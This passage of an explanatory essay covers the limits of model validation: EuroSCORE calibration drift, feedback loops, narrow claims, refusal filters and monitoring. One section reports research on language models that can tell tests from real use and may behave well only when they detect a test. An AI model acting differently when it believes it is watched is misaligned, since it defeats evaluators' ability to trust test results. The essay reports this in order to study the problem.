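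Each of these claims depends on an assumption that somebody has to defend:

| Claim | Assumption | Who can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is between 85.5% and 95.5% | At most 10% of inputs are of untested kinds, and the model does as well on the tested kinds as before | The buyer, by sampling its own recent inputs |
| Error is below the second distance bound | Some single model does well in both places | Specialists who know both places, or anyone with labels from the new one |
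| Accuracy is above 67% in 95% of new settings | New settings come from the same population as the tested ones | Whoever chose the test sites, together with the sales staff |
| No new setting is worse than the worst so far | New settings are mixtures of the tested ones | Specialists who can compare patients and equipment |
| AUC stays high on compressed images | Real compression stays within the tested range | The hospital's technical staff |

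### Why nobody may know the data in advance

Even a buyer who knows its current data well may not know next year's. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted an average risk of 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. At the end, it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died, so its overestimate had grown from a factor of 1.4 to one of 2.7. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, which means it still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, even though its risk estimates had become far too high.

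Using a model can also change the data. Suppose a model correctly predicts that each of 1,000 patients has a 20% risk of kidney injury. Without the warning, about 200 would be injured. Doctors change these patients' medicines, which halves the risk, so only about 100 are injured. The model now seems to overestimate the risk by a factor of two, although its warnings worked. If the hospital retrains it on the new records, the next version may learn that such patients are fairly safe, and doctors who trust it may stop changing their medicines. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment.

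Decisions based on a model can also determine which outcomes anyone sees. An employer that uses a model to choose applicants learns how well its hires perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, warn that such feedback affects both who gets opportunities and whose results enter later training data. A model that wrongly rejects a group of applicants may never receive the data that would correct it.

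The problem is harder still for a chatbot, because a user's next message depends on the chatbot's last reply, the design of the interface and what the user wants to do. Mukundan and colleagues argue that writing down a probability distribution over possible conversations gives no reason to believe that future conversations will follow it, and that records of past conversations can't show whether they will. They conclude that a benchmark average can't serve as a guarantee when nobody can justify the link between test data and future use.

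Their argument is strong against guarantees but weaker against forecasts. By replaying past conversations, OpenAI predicted the direction of most large changes in misbehaviour, though not the exact rates, so those conversations contain useful information about future ones. Mukundan and colleagues also accept that a narrower product may have a defensible distribution. A chatbot that only reschedules appointments might be an example.

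### Models that can tell a test from real use

Some language models can recognise when they are being tested. This creates a difference between testing and use, and more tests of the same kind won't remove it. If a model behaves well only when the situation looks like a test, good scores on a hundred tests may all depend on that cue, much as the good scores on the digits depended on colour.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to sort records of tests from records of real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The experiment measured how well models can make this distinction when asked, not whether they think about being tested during ordinary work or act differently because of it. However, the paper cites experiments in which changing a model's internal signals of being tested also changed its safety-related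 behaviour.

Developers can compare their evaluations with real traffic by how often the model's output states that it is being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates in both for most of its safety tests, but not for attempts to break the model's safeguards. A large difference would suggest that the tests look artificial, but a small one is only mildly reassuring because, as the report notes, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output.

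### Why no model is simply "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model can be called "validated" without qualification, because patients and the ways of measuring them differ between places and change over time. In medicine, people often use the term after a model has done well on one outside dataset.

One example is a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The number of deaths in a new group could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted. A good result in one of those countries would therefore have been weak evidence that the model was valid in another.

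Differences in measurement can also make a model look more skilful than it is. A network that detected hip fractures in X-rays had an AUC of 0.78 on an ordinary test set. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the type of scanner and the urgency of the order, it dropped to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

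Van Calster and colleagues argue that even good, consistent results at dozens of varied sites, though important and reassuring, don't guarantee that a model will perform well at the next site or for future patients. They want more validation studies and recommend testing a model locally before a hospital starts using it. But they question journals' demands that every paper on a new model include an external validation, because researchers may respond by reporting the one setting where their model did well.

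*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* notes that "validation" has no consistent meaning and that readers may wrongly take it as approval for use in clinics. A company could avoid this confusion by stating where, when and on which patients it tested the model, along with the result, as in "AUC of 0.80 among adult inpatients at these six hospitals in 2025".

### Narrower claims, refusals and monitoring

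Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require explicit boundaries of this kind, covering tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, with evidence for each. The online shop could claim 90% accuracy for complaints written in Polish or Spanish through its app, and make no claim about phone calls. Such a claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't protect anyone if staff give the model phone transcripts anyway. It can also be too narrow to be useful, for example if it excludes new scanners and a hospital has one.

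Software can enforce part of the boundary by refusing unfamiliar inputs and passing them to a person. The detector in the earlier example is 95% accurate on tested kinds of X-ray, and 10% of its inputs are of other kinds. If a filter refuses 80% of the X-rays of untested kinds and mistakenly refuses 5% of the others, radiologists have to read 12.5% of all X-rays without the detector. Only about 2.3% of the remaining X-rays are of untested kinds, so the detector's accuracy on the remaining X-rays is between 92.8% and 95.1%, if the mistaken refusals are unrelated to its errors. Without the filter, the range is 85.5% to 95.5%.

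However, the company can measure the 80% only on unfamiliar inputs it already has, and the filter may do worse on others. Many filters rely on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, and Mukundan and colleagues note that such estimates can fail under distribution shift. A filter also wouldn't help with the reversed colours. The training data contains red and green versions of every digit, so each new image looks familiar. Only the relation between colour and label has changed, and a filter can't detect that from the images alone.

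Detecting such a change requires labels from actual use, which monitoring is meant to provide. Suppose radiologists check a random sample of 100 of the detector's answers each week and raise an alarm if accuracy is at least two standard errors below the expected 90%. If true accuracy drops to 85%, one week's sample has roughly a 40% chance of triggering the alarm. Combining four weeks' samples raises that chance to nearly 90%. If the detector reads 2,000 X-rays a week, it will make about 400 extra mistakes in those four weeks. Checking more answers each week would shorten the delay but take more of the radiologists' time.

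The hospital also has to monitor the right quantity. Tracking only EuroSCORE's AUC would have shown nothing wrong for ten years, while comparing predicted and actual deaths would have revealed the problem. Even that comparison can mislead when a model's warnings lead to treatment, as in the kidney example.

When monitoring finds a problem, the developer can recalibrate or retrain the model, but the new version needs its own tests, which also cover only one period. Monitoring works best for mistakes that happen often, show up quickly and can be corrected, such as sending a complaint to the wrong department. It protects much less against a rare mistake that kills a patient, because the death may be the first sign of the problem.
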